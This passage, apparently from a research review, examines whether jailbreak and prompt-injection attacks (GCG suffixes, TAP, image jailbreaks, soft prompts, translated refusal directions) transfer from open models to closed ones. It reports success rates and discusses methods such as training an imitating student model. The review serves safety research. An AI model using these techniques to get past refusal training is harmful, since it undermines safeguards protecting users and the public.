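The gap is wider in a test of AI agents. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) studies prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page so that a model working for someone else will carry them out. Unlike a jailbreak, a prompt injection may call for an action the model would normally take for its user, such as sending an email. Software checks whether the agent has carried out the unauthorised action, which avoids the problem of unreliable judges.

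On the small open model Qwen3 4B, TAP succeeded in about 45% of trials and GCG in about 24%. On GPT-5, TAP succeeded in 4.5% to 4.7% of trials, while GCG strings transferred from open models succeeded in less than 1%. But TAP had searched for attacks on GPT-5 itself, with a second copy of GPT-5 writing them. The version of TAP designed to work across tasks also fell to 0% on GPT-5 in a travel-booking setting that it had not trained on. So TAP's ordinary-language attacks were stronger, but the experiment doesn't show that they would have transferred from an open model.

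### Closed models of 2025 and 2026

Many recent papers still test attacks on old models. *TAO-Attack* (2026) reports that a suffix built on Vicuna with an improved gradient method had an 82% success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but low rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini Flash models. *SALSA* (2026) counts a request as a success if any of 100 suffixes works. By that rule, it reports 99% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but only 22% for an earlier suffix generator on GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 Turbo has been an easy target since 2023, so high success rates on it are weak evidence about any other closed model.

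Tests on newer models give much lower figures. In the comparison that found 31.3% on GPT-4.1, transferred GCG suffixes scored 0.0% on GPT-5, as did the plain requests, PAIR, TAP and the human-written jailbreaks. GPT-5 was still vulnerable to the paper's own attack, which uses a different method from GCG. Its strongest version reached 18.7%, though that figure comes from the team that designed it.

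In the most detailed recent test, Hofer and colleagues took GCG strings found on Qwen3 4B and tried them, unchanged, on seven other models. They used only 20 combinations of user task and malicious instruction, chosen because the strings had worked on them at least sometimes on Qwen3 4B, so success rates would probably be lower on unselected combinations. The first figure in each cell is for strings built for one task, and the second is for strings built to work across tasks.

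| Model | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (source) | 61.3 / 47.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 24.7 / 36.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 24.4 / 29.6 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 21.7 / 22.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 / 7.7 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | each below 2 / below 2 |

Attacks transferred substantially within the Qwen family, even to a model with almost 60 times as many parameters, but these models were all open. Among the closed models, the attack success rate exceeded 2% only on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where it was 7.7%, and that could come from as few as two of the 20 combinations. The optimised strings also surround a plain statement of the attacker's instruction. On Qwen3 4B, that statement alone succeeded in roughly a quarter of trials in one of the four settings and a fifth in another, so some of the transfer within the family may not be due to the optimised text.

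In the same study, gradients added little. Hofer and colleagues replaced the gradient-guided token changes in the search on Qwen3 4B with random ones and kept everything else the same. The random version succeeded in about 33% of trials, compared with about 25% for the gradient version. Open weights may therefore be useful mainly because an attacker can score as many candidates as they like without a provider monitoring or charging for each query.

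In 2023 a single suffix worked on about a third of requests to GPT-4, but by late 2025 transferred strings almost always failed on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tests differ in their tasks, source models and ways of counting success, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The cause is also unclear, because outsiders can't easily tell whether the attacks failed because of better refusal training or filters that catch strange-looking text. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, and there appear to be no published tests of gradient-only suffixes on them.

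## Why does the same input work on different models?

Two language models from different companies have no parameters in common, yet the same input can get past the refusal training of both. One possible explanation is that the models organise text in similar ways, so whatever misleads one also misleads the other. Another is that inputs that transfer have a similar effect on each model's refusal direction. The models may also just have weak safety training, in which case almost any strong jailbreak would work on all of them. If similarity matters most, an attacker benefits from finding an open model that resembles the closed target, but if the main cause is weak training, better training should stop transferred attacks whichever open model they come from.

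### Models that organise harmless text in the same way

Angell and colleagues tested the first explanation on 20 open models from the Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen 2.5 families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. All date from 2024, and their developers have since released newer models. The team applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 inputs. The strategies include role-play, appeals to authority, ciphers and two sets of GCG suffixes built by other teams. The team collected ten answers to each input from every model, about two million in total, and scored them from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT.

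To measure how alike two models are, the team used no harmful text at all. They gave both models the same 10,000 everyday instructions and recorded the activations at the last token, about four fifths of the way through the layers. For each instruction, they then listed the 100 other instructions whose vectors lay closest. The lists contain only instructions, so researchers can compare them even when the two models use vectors of different lengths. Mutual nearest-neighbour similarity is the overlap between the lists:

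$$m = \frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{|G_A \cup G_B|}$$

Here $G_A$ is the set of all links from an instruction to its neighbours in model A, and $G_B$ is the corresponding set for model B.

Suppose two models each have 100 neighbours for a request for a soup recipe, and 60 of them are the same. Each model also has 40 neighbours that the other lacks, so the two lists contain 140 different instructions, and the similarity is 60/140, or 0.43. If the lists were unrelated, about one neighbour in 100 would match by chance, for a similarity of 0.005. Angell and colleagues rarely saw values above 0.5, which corresponds to about 67 shared neighbours.

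They then tested how well an input's strength, meaning its mean score on the source model, predicts success on the target, meaning at least one answer that scores 0.5 or more. They measured this with the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen input that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen input that failed. An AUROC of 0.5 means that strength on the source predicts no better than chance, and 1 means that it separates successes from failures perfectly. For each pair of models, they averaged the AUROCs from using each model as the source.

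No pair of highly similar models had a low AUROC, but AUROC varied among dissimilar pairs and was high for some. In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) described the overall correlation as loose. It was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

The 380 pairs give only 190 distinct points, because they count each direction separately and the similarity and averaged AUROC are the same both ways. Only six of the models have at least 14 billion parameters, so the stronger correlation among them is based on 15 points, and three of those six models are 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama. The team also chose the layer for measuring similarity because it predicted transfer best, which probably makes similarity look somewhat more predictive than it is.

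The AUROC can be high even when few attacks succeed. If only five of the 10,329 inputs work on the target, and those five are also the strongest on the source, the AUROC is a perfect 1, although more than 99.9% of the inputs fail on the target. The finding is that similar models tend to be vulnerable to the same inputs, which may be few.

The type of attack also matters. In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, the published version of the study, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026) report that persona-style prompts transferred far more often than ciphers. They argue that attacks in ordinary language exploit representations that the models share, while ciphers depend on the quirks of one model. A simpler possible explanation is that many models can't read the ciphers. In his talk, Angell described a model that misread a request with its vowels removed and offered harmless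 help. StrongREJECT gives such an answer a low score. Some of the 20 models are also very small, which may make them less able to decode ciphers. Comparing only models that can decode a given cipher would help to separate the two explanations.

### Training one model to resemble another

Similar models usually come from the same family and often share training data, so a correlation can't show that similarity itself causes transfer. Angell and colleagues therefore tried to increase similarity directly by training an open "student" model to imitate another model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They then developed attacks on the student and used them against the target, the model it had imitated. They used three pairs from different families: Qwen 2.5 7B imitating Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B imitating Qwen 2.5 7B, and Qwen 2.5 14B imitating Gemma 2 27B. The target never received a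 harmful request while the student was being trained. The training data also included the student's own refusals because, as Angell explained, imitating harmless answers without them destroys the student's safety training.

Similarity rose quickly and then levelled off in all three pairs. It rose most in the Gemma and Qwen pair, from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours in 100 to about 59. The other two pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. However, the 10,000 instructions used to measure similarity came from the same collection as the 52,000 used for training, so the gain might be smaller on instructions the student had not seen.

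The team tested transfer in two ways. In the first, they kept the original 10,329 inputs, selected those that were strong on the student, and averaged their success on the target. The average rose during training in every pair because the set of inputs that counted as strong on the student changed. The inputs themselves and the target stayed the same, so the rise doesn't mean that the jailbreaks became more effective.

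For example, suppose four jailbreaks work on the student before training, but only two of them work on the target. The transfer rate is 50%. If the student then learns to refuse the two that the target refuses, only the other two still work on the student, and the rate rises to 100% even though no jailbreak has become stronger. An attacker would still benefit, because the student now better predicts which known jailbreaks will work on the target.

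One of Angell's examples shows this kind of change. Qwen 2.5 7B was very vulnerable to a well-known persona prompt, with an average score of about 0.9, while Llama 3.1 8B usually refused it. After Qwen learned to imitate Llama's harmless answers, it began to refuse the prompt too. Angell warned against drawing large conclusions from this case because it was the only jailbreak for which he had seen this happen.

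The second test is better evidence because the team built new attacks. They ran GCG on each student before and after the training and sent the resulting suffixes to the target. Suffixes found on the trained students transferred better in all three pairs and at every strength threshold. Angell called the improvement marginal for the smallest models and reported a relative gain of almost 50% or more for the larger ones.

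Greater similarity may explain this improvement, but the training could also have helped in other ways. The search for suffixes aimed for a reply that the student had written with its refusal direction removed. A student trained on the target's answers probably writes more like the target, so that reply would use wording the target is more likely to produce. This could matter a good deal, since most of the gain in transfer that Yang and colleagues found came from dropping the fixed opening phrase. The training may also have made the student harder to attack, in which case the suffixes that still worked on it would be stronger against any model. Sending the same suffixes to an unrelated third model would test this. If they also worked better there, the students' resemblance to their targets could not be the reason. The reported comparisons cover only transfer from each student to the model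 it had imitated.

A listener at the talk raised a similar point about the persona prompt, asking whether the student had learned its resistance from the teacher or whether any extra training would have had the same effect. Angell replied that he didn't have enough evidence to tell. Training a student on the answers of a different, less resistant teacher would be a reasonable control.

Imitation barely changed the similarity between models in the same family, as when a smaller Llama model imitated Llama 3 8B. Angell and colleagues attribute this to the imitating model's limited capacity. They add that small models in a family have often already learned from a larger one or from the same data.

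### How a suffix moves the activations

Ball and colleagues studied refusal, which Angell and colleagues' measure leaves out. They looked at how suffixes affect the refusal direction in four open models: Qwen 2.5 3B, Vicuna 13B, Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3.2 1B. For each model, they ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests and tested every suffix on the other 99 requests, for a total of 990,000 trials per model. A language model judged the answers, and a person who checked 2,000 of them agreed with it 98.65% of the time.

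The team compared three quantities, all measured from the activations:

- *Refusal connectivity* is how far the plain request, with no suffix, already points along the refusal direction.
- *Suffix push* is how much the suffix reduces that component.
- *Orthogonal shift* is how far the suffix moves the activations at right angles to the refusal direction.

In the earlier toy model of the refusal direction, the unit vector was (0.6, 0.8), and a harmful request at (7, 1) had a component of 5 along it, which is the request's refusal connectivity. If a suffix moves the activation to (6, −2), this component falls to 6 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.8 = 2, so the suffix push is 3. The component at right angles, along (0.8, −0.6), rises from 5 to 6, so the orthogonal shift is 1. Ball and colleagues multiply by the full refusal vector instead of the unit vector, which rescales refusal connectivity and suffix push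 but doesn't change the comparison between suffixes.

They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of success change with each quantity while the others stay fixed. Each coefficient in the table is the change in the log-odds when a quantity increases by one standard deviation, so a positive coefficient means success becomes more likely. Results marked "n.s." are not statistically significant. The last two columns cover transfer between models.

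| | Qwen 2.5 | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 | Llama 3.2 to Qwen 2.5 | Qwen 2.5 to Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (n.s.) | −1.26 | −1.64 (n.s.) |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 | 1.34 | −0.99 (n.s.) |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1.59 (n.s.) |
| Share of variation explained | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.04 |

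Suffix push had the largest effect in every model except Vicuna, where refusal connectivity mattered more. For an average request and suffix on Qwen, the fitted equation gives a success rate of about 3%, and a push one standard deviation stronger raises it to about 39%. On Llama 3.2, an increase of one standard deviation raises the rate only from 0.14% to 0.41%. The three quantities also explain much less of the variation in Llama 3.2 than in the other models.

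Considered alone, a larger orthogonal shift was associated with more success in all four models, but the association became negative in Vicuna and Llama 2 once the regression included the other quantities. Suffixes that move the activations a long way in one direction probably tend to move them a long way in the other too, which makes the separate effects hard to estimate. A suffix built for one request was only slightly more likely to work on another request with a similar meaning.

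Suffix push should predict success, since removing the refusal direction outright also makes models comply. The regression confirms the link across a very large number of suffixes. It gives less insight into why a particular string pushes against refusal, or why that string should have the same effect in a model with different parameters.

Ball and colleagues also ran two experiments to see whether changing these quantities changes success. In the first, they had Vicuna reword each request ten times and checked whether versions less aligned with the refusal direction were easier to jailbreak. They were, but the correlations were only −0.08 for Qwen and −0.18 for Llama 3.2, or about 0.6% and 3% of the variation. Some of the rewordings could also present the request as hypothetical, which might weaken refusal for other reasons.

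In the second experiment, the team changed the GCG search on Llama 3.2 to favour suffixes with a larger push or a larger orthogonal shift. With the best of six settings for each, favouring the push raised the success rate from 1.4% to 2.1%, and favouring the orthogonal shift raised it from 1.5% to 2.7%. At the strongest settings, both versions did worse than the ordinary search. The orthogonal-shift result rests on only 100 suffixes per setting, and choosing the best setting afterwards exaggerates the gain. The team tested the suffixes only on Llama 3.2, so the results concern transfer between requests, not between models.

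Other evidence suggests that different jailbreaks may work through a common mechanism inside one model. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) extracted a vector from the activations for one class of jailbreaks and found that the vector also made other, dissimilar classes less effective. Angell was more doubtful in his talk. He suggested that nonsense suffixes may exploit superposition, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions can't all be at right angles. In the toy model, a harmless feature unrelated to refusal has direction (0, −1), which has a component of −0.8 along the refusal direction. Activating that feature with a strength of 5 would lower the refusal component by 4.

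This kind of interference should depend on how a particular model arranges its features, so there is no obvious reason for a string that causes it in one model to cause it in another. That would fit the poor record of GCG suffixes on recent closed models. Angell didn't think interference necessarily explained persona prompts, the most successful attacks in his data, and suspected that different attacks use different mechanisms.

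### Why transfer can work in only one direction

Ball and colleagues' suffixes transferred better from Llama 3.2 to Qwen than from Qwen to Llama 3.2. Similarity between the two models can't explain this difference, because mutual nearest-neighbour similarity has the same value in both directions. The averaged AUROC would also hide such a difference.

The cause may lie in either model. Suffixes that work on Llama 3.2, the more resistant of the two, may be stronger in general. But Qwen was the easiest of the four models to attack with its own suffixes, so it may be vulnerable to suffixes from almost any model. Reversing the direction of transfer changes both the source and the target, and the team examined only this pair. Testing both sets of suffixes on the same third model would show whether those from Llama 3.2 are stronger.

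An attack on a leading closed model will usually resemble transfer from a less resistant model to a more resistant one, which is the harder direction. So few transfers succeeded in that direction that none of the three quantities had a statistically significant effect. Suffix push did help predict success for transfer from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, but Ball and colleagues don't specify which model they measured it in. They note that the results resemble those for Qwen alone, which may mean they used Qwen's activations. If so, the finding helps explain transfer after the fact but would be little use to an attacker, who can't see a closed target's activations.

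A suffix might push strongly against refusal in the source model and hardly at all in the target. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* by Lin, Han and colleagues (2025), which Angell and colleagues cite, traces failed transfer to the suffix's dependency on its source model. On this account, models differ in how they detect the intent behind a request, so a suffix can obscure harmful intent from the source model while another model still detects it and refuses. The overfitting that Zou and colleagues suspected late in their search fits this explanation.

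Lin and colleagues' account is compatible with a role for suffix push, and researchers could test both ideas by measuring each suffix's push in the source and target models. If suffixes fail to transfer because they depend too closely on the source model, the failed suffixes should have a large push in the source and a small one in the target. If they have a large push in both models and the target still refuses, something other than the refusal direction must be responsible.

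### Similarity or weak safety training?

Angell and colleagues present their results as evidence against the view that transfer is a quirk of safety training. Their best argument is that suffixes built on the trained students transferred better even though the target's safety training stayed the same, so a weak target can't be the whole explanation. But none of their experiments varied the target's safety training, so they don't show how much it contributes.

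Another listener at Angell's talk suggested a thought experiment comparing a Llama model just before and just after its refusal training. The two versions would probably represent harmless text in almost the same way, but only one would refuse harmful requests. Angell answered that harmless text is a harder test of his hypothesis, so a correlation found that way is more impressive. This is a reasonable defence of the correlation, but it doesn't remove the counterexample, and he accepted that one could construct such cases.

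Meade and colleagues' imitation of Llama 2 7B Chat is close to a real case. It shared the original's base model and refused plain requests, but it was far easier to attack with GCG. Two models with the same base probably organise harmless text in similar ways, although there appears to be no published measurement for this pair. Safety training therefore seems able to change a model's vulnerability a lot, even when the two models are highly similar. The wide gap between Llama 3 8B and a Mistral model in *AnchorRep* also suggests this.

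The two explanations conflict less than they appear to, because safety training affects how many jailbreaks succeed on a model, while similarity seems to affect which ones succeed. The AUROC measures only the latter. Suppose a developer improves a model's training until 1% of a set of jailbreaks work on it instead of 40%. Those that still work might be the inputs that are strongest on a similar open model, so the AUROC could stay high while the risk from any one input fell sharply.

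This would also reconcile Angell and colleagues' results with the recent tests on closed models. Angell's team draws on the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on similar representations. If that is right and similarity drives transfer, attacks should transfer more easily as models improve. Yet transferred strings have done worse on newer closed models. Better refusal training or filters could have outweighed any growth in similarity. It's also possible that nonsense strings never depended much on the kind of similarity the team measured, since most of the team's 33 strategies use readable or encoded text.

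Researchers still disagree about whether text attacks need models to have similar representations in order to transfer. According to *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), attacks on a model's input can transfer readily, while attacks on internal representations transfer only if the geometry of those representations is aligned between models.

Angell and colleagues used 20 models, all of them open. Outsiders can't calculate how similar an open model is to a closed one, because that requires the closed model's activations. They could still train a student on the closed model's harmless answers, which anyone with ordinary access can collect. But in the three student-target pairs the team tested, the target was at most about 2.3 times as large as the student. The leading closed models are probably much larger than most open models an outsider could afford to train. Angell and colleagues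 suggest that a student's capacity limits how similar it can become to its target. If so, the method may work less well on the leading closed models.

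## Can a refusal direction, or an explanation, be moved to a closed model?

A refusal direction is meaningful only in the coordinates of the model it came from, so it would need translating before it could work in a closed model. Researchers have translated such vectors between open models. An explanation doesn't need translating, but someone still has to check that it holds for the closed model.

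### Why a vector needs translating

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues work through a simple case in which two networks give identical outputs for every input. The first network turns an input *x* into activations φ(*x*) and reads its output from them with a fixed vector *w*:

$$f(x) = w\cdot\phi(x)$$

The second network holds the same information in different coordinates, which an invertible matrix *Q* relates to the first:

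$$\tilde{\phi}(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde{w} = Q^{T}w$$

*Q* cancels in the second network's output, since $(Q^{T}w)\cdot(Q^{-1}\phi(x)) = w\cdot\phi(x)$, so the two networks give the same output for every input. An attack that changes the input therefore transfers perfectly. If the attacker instead adds a vector δ to the activations, the first network's output changes by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second's by $w\cdot(Q\delta)$. These changes are equal only if *Q* preserves the component of δ along *w*.

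The earlier toy model illustrates this. A harmful request at (7, 1) had a refusal score of 5 along the unit vector (0.6, 0.8), and subtracting (3, 4) reduced the score to zero. Suppose a second network has the same representations, rotated a quarter turn counterclockwise. The request is now at (−1, 7), the refusal direction is (−0.8, 0.6), and the score is still 5. Subtracting the original (3, 4) leaves the request at (−4, 3), which also scores 5, so the attack has no effect. But an attacker who knows about the rotation can apply it to (3, 4) to get the vector (−4, 3). Subtracting this vector from the request at (−1, 7) leaves (3, 4), which scores zero.

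To see how often a vector would work without translation, Gupta and colleagues let *Q* be a random rotation or reflection. For a given length, the most damaging vector points straight along *w*. The transfer ratio *R* is its effect on the second network divided by its effect on the first, which equals the cosine of the angle between *w* and *Qw*. With *H* numbers in each activation vector, *R* averages zero, and its typical size is

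$$\mathbb{E}|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

For *H* = 4,096, this is about 0.0125. A vector that lowers the refusal score by 5 in the source would typically change it by about 0.06 in the target, and would be equally likely to raise or lower it. Only the chance of a large ratio falls exponentially with dimension, although Gupta and colleagues describe the harm itself as falling that way. At 4,096 dimensions, the chance of a ratio of 0.1 or more in either direction is below three in a billion. The typical ratio falls much more slowly, halving only when the number of dimensions quadruples.

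Real models need not behave like random rotations of each other. Two models fine-tuned from the same parent start with identical coordinates and may stay close to them. If they do, *Q* is close to the identity matrix and the ratio is close to 1. Unrelated models differ by more than a rotation. They can have different widths, and their later layers do much more than read one fixed vector. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their theory is too simple to represent real networks.

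The assumption of identical outputs matters most for the claim about inputs. Real models often respond differently to the same text, and transferred strings almost always failed on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The derivation explains how text attacks can transfer, but it doesn't predict that they will.

### Classifiers and soft prompts

Gupta and colleagues first tested the idea on ten image classifiers that had the same architecture and training data and differed only in their random seed. They searched for a single pattern of noise that would make a classifier mistake 20 pictures of one class for a particular other class. Noise added to the pixels worked about as well, or slightly less well, on classifiers they had not used in the search. Noise added to the activations worked on the classifiers used in the search but rarely on others. Stronger noise didn't help, and neither did searching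 on as many as seven classifiers at once. Noise in the earliest layer they tested sometimes transferred, perhaps because the networks had not yet diverged much there.

Models trained with the same recipe can still end up with different coordinates. The ten classifiers had more in common than most pairs of language models do, but their coordinates differed because each started from different random weights.

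For language models, the team used soft prompts, which are vectors that a search adjusts freely and that go before the vectors for the user's words. These vectors need not correspond to real words, so nobody could type them into a chat window. The team grouped eight open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, by width so that a soft prompt built on one model would fit the others in its group. They then built five soft prompts of 80 vectors each for every model. Most of these did not make the other models' answers more harmful.

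The evidence is weaker than the theory would suggest. Gupta and colleagues say their conclusions are limited because success on the source model varied a good deal from run to run. For the comparison with text attacks, they cite Zou and colleagues' 2023 results instead of testing text suffixes on the same eight models.

A better test used 13 related models, which the team made by fine-tuning a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters on three data sets and saving versions along the way. Soft prompts found on one version consistently worked on the others, often as well as they did on the source version. The average cosine similarity between two models' activations for the same text was above 0.9 for any pair of these related models and below 0.05 for independently developed models.

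The team also computed centred kernel alignment, a similarity measure that, like mutual nearest-neighbour similarity, ignores rotations. It was above 0.99 for the relatives but also reached 0.99 for some independent pairs. Those pairs may organise text in much the same way, but in different coordinates, as in the derivation, so a translation between them might exist. But the measurement used only 100 texts, and a sample that small can make models look more alike than they are.

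### Why image jailbreaks failed to transfer

Gupta and colleagues wanted to explain an earlier failure involving vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. In a common design, a vision encoder turns the picture into vectors, and a small network called a projector converts these into vectors that a language model can process alongside its text. An attacker with the weights can use gradients to adjust the pixels until the model answers harmful requests.

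Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested image jailbreaks on more than 40 open models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. The images always jailbroke the models they were built on but hardly affected any others. Transfer remained weak even when two models shared a vision encoder or a language model, and even when the team built one image against eight models at once.

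The team then tested transfer between nearly identical models. Four models started from the same weights, and three of them were trained on additional data. An image built on the first model raised the harmfulness scores of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the first. In another test, the team built an image on a model that had made one pass through its training data. After three passes, the same model scored only about 40% with the image, compared with 30% without an attack. Images did not transfer at all from a model trained in one stage to an otherwise identical model trained in two.

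Transfer was strong only when Schaeffer and colleagues built an image against eight close relatives of the target. It nearly reached the maximum score on most targets but still failed on the two-stage model. An outsider attacking a closed model is unlikely to have eight such close relatives. The team also had no mathematical definition of "highly similar", so an attacker could not tell in advance which models were similar enough.

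According to Gupta and colleagues, these images failed to transfer because they act like changes to the activations. The language model receives an image only as vectors from the projector, and each model's projector produces different vectors. To test this, they first built text suffixes on pairs of vision-language models from the same collection and tried them on 14 others, without an image. Success ranged from 0% to 100% and tended to be higher when the models shared a language model. They then skipped the projector and optimised the vectors it would have produced. These attacks transferred, which suggests that the models diverge at the projector.

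The derivation alone does not explain why the image jailbreaks failed to transfer. Pixels are an input, so it implies that image attacks should transfer, as pixel noise did between the ten classifiers. Gupta and colleagues have to add that vision-language models differ more in how they process images than in how they process text. The projector experiment supports this, but the derivation does not imply it. Other teams have built images that transfer, for example by giving the picture a readable meaning or by aiming for a narrower effect than a universal jailbreak. Most leading models now learn from images and text together, without a separate projector, and Gupta and colleagues did not test that design.

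### Translating vectors between open models

If two models hold similar information in different coordinates, a researcher can estimate the translation. The usual method is to run the same texts through both models, record pairs of activations **a**_S and **a**_T from the source and the target, and fit a matrix *W* and an offset **b** so that

$$\mathbf{a}_T \approx W\mathbf{a}_S + \mathbf{b}$$

To translate a direction, the researcher multiplies it by *W* and rescales the result to unit length. The researcher leaves out the offset because it shifts all points equally and so doesn't affect directions. *W* does not have to be square, so the two models can have different widths.

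*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect such a matrix to exist. Models that share a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and training data may learn the same underlying features, which each model compresses into its own smaller space. A linear map can then convert vectors from one model's space to the other's by way of the shared features. This requires both models to activate the same features with about the same strength. In one example, a vector mapped from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model made a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model write about dogs.

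A map of this kind loses information. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) measured how much in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. They began processing a text in one model, translated the activations partway through, and let the other model finish. Alone, Gemma 2 2B had a prediction loss of 2.52 and Gemma 2 9B had 2.36, where lower is better. Both combinations did worse than either model alone, with a loss of 3.28 when the text started in the 2B model and 2.73 when it started in the 9B model. A small model probably lacks some of the detail that the later layers of a larger one rely on.

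Chen and colleagues also translated steering vectors that make a model reply in a particular language. Most worked either well or poorly, and those for languages that appear more often did better. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well. Among individual sparse-autoencoder features in GPT-2, those for sentence structure transferred fairly consistently, while those for meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. Refusal depends on meaning, so success with other vectors is limited evidence that a refusal direction would transfer.

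*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tested whether refusal itself can be moved between models with different architectures. It translated the refusal direction, then either strengthened it in the target on jailbroken prompts or removed it on harmful ones. As a control, it translated a random direction and removed any part along the target's own refusal direction. It also repeated the translation with a map that can only rotate, and concluded that the models share their representation of refusal up to a rotation. This is close to the case in the derivation, where a copied vector fails but a rotated one works.

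A rotation can turn any one direction into any other, so the rotation test is less decisive than it may seem. The map was also fitted on a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, so the fitting could have aligned the two refusal directions because the contrast between the two kinds of prompt was prominent in the data. Fitting the map on harmless text alone would avoid this problem.

In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) transferred a direction associated with harmful tool calls from a smaller model to a larger one in the same family. They studied models that can call software tools, for example to filter job applicants. This direction is related to the refusal direction but not the same, since a model can refuse in words and make the harmful call anyway. They found the direction in the smaller model, translated it with a map fitted only on harmless requests, and added it to the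 larger model. Their method built on work by Oozeer and colleagues, who used learned maps in 2025 to carry safety interventions from smaller to larger models. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in the share of responses with a harmful call, based on 800 responses per condition.

| Smaller to larger model | Translated direction added | Larger model's own direction added | Translated direction subtracted |
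|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B to 27B | +76.01 | +0.88 | not applied |
| Ministral 3 8B to 14B | +3.62 | +7.38 | −7.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B to 70B | +27.50 | +76.82 | −35.15 |

Random directions changed the rate by at most 1.63 points in the larger models, so the translated directions had a specific effect. The interventions changed accuracy in ordinary tool use only slightly, by between −2.84 and +1.20 points.

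In the most striking result, the smaller Qwen model supplied a far more effective direction than the larger one did. The larger model rarely made harmful calls, which probably left too few examples for finding a good direction in its own activations. A less safe model from the same family can supply those examples.

The Llama result is harder to interpret. A direction computed from randomly shuffled labels raised harmful calls by 46.50 points, compared with 27.50 for the translated direction, so the increase may have little to do with what the smaller model had learned about harmful calls. The reduction ranged from 12.38 to 38.62 points depending on the judge, and no person checked the labels. Some of the gap between the translated direction and Llama's own exists because the team added Llama's own direction twice as strongly.

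An outsider can't do any of this with a closed model. Bonás and colleagues needed the larger model's activations to fit the map and choose a layer, and they had to observe its behaviour under intervention to choose a strength. They then had to write the vector into its activations. A closed model's provider can do all of this, and might use a small open model to find a safety direction that is rarely evident in its own model.

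### Do open and closed models answer for the same reasons?

Outsiders can at least test some kinds of explanation on a closed model by changing its input. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, did this with eleven models from four families: four Llama models, four Qwen 2.5 models, OpenAI's closed GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Their main test used 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each with a short passage. It required only the probabilities that a model assigned to the two answers, which give the log-odds

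$$\ell = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$$

The team measured each sentence's importance by deleting it and calculating the change in the log-odds. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, so its log-odds are ln 9, or about 2.2. If deleting the second sentence reduces the probability to 0.5, the log-odds fall to zero, so the sentence's importance is 2.2. Another model might also start at 0.9 but fall to 0.5 only when the third sentence is deleted. The two models would give the same answer with the same confidence but base it on different evidence.

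For each pair of models, Chlenski and colleagues calculated *r*², the share of the variation in one model's values that a straight-line fit to the other model's values explains. The table gives the median *r*² across pairs, first for the log-odds and then for the importance of each sentence.

| Pairs and questions | Agreement on answers | Agreement on important sentences |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, all questions | 0.718 | 0.451 |
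| Open with closed, all questions | 0.669 | 0.404 |
| All pairs, correct answer "yes" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| All pairs, correct answer "no" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Both models right, answer "yes" | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Both models right, answer "no" | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Over all questions, models agreed more on the answers than on which sentences were important to those answers, and the same was true in 360 of 385 comparisons across seven test settings. Between open and closed models, agreement on important sentences ranged from 0.031 to 0.555, so the choice of open model matters a lot. Agreement on single words was even lower, with a median of 0.168 across all pairs.

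The lower rows show that the comparison is partly an artefact of pooling the questions. Suppose two models both give log-odds of around +3 when the answer is "yes" and −3 when it is "no", each with unrelated random variation of about 1. Over equal numbers of both kinds of question, *r*² is 0.81, even though neither model's confidence helps predict the other's within each kind. The effect of deleting a sentence is measured within one model on the same question, so the difference between "yes" and "no" questions cancels out.

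When both models answered correctly, the order reversed, and agreement was higher on which sentences were important than on confidence. Part of this reversal comes from keeping only correct answers, which removes much of the variation in the log-odds, so Chlenski and colleagues present it as a diagnostic. But agreement on important sentences also rose, from 0.451 to above 0.5, so an explanation from an open model seems more likely to transfer when both models answer correctly.

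The earlier conference abstract of *Surrogate Fidelity* called agreement on predictions "necessary but insufficient" for transferring an insight about a model's mechanism to a closed model. The later figures still support "insufficient", but they make "necessary" doubtful, at least for explanations about which sentences matter, because the models' explanations overlapped more in the cases where their confidence agreed least.

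### Similar internals, different reasons

With the open models, Chlenski and colleagues could also check whether models with similar internals respond for similar reasons. They looked at attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token. Average attention patterns were very similar across the open models, with a median *r*² of 0.904. But one model's attention barely predicted which sentences mattered to another, with median *r*² values of 0.005 or less.

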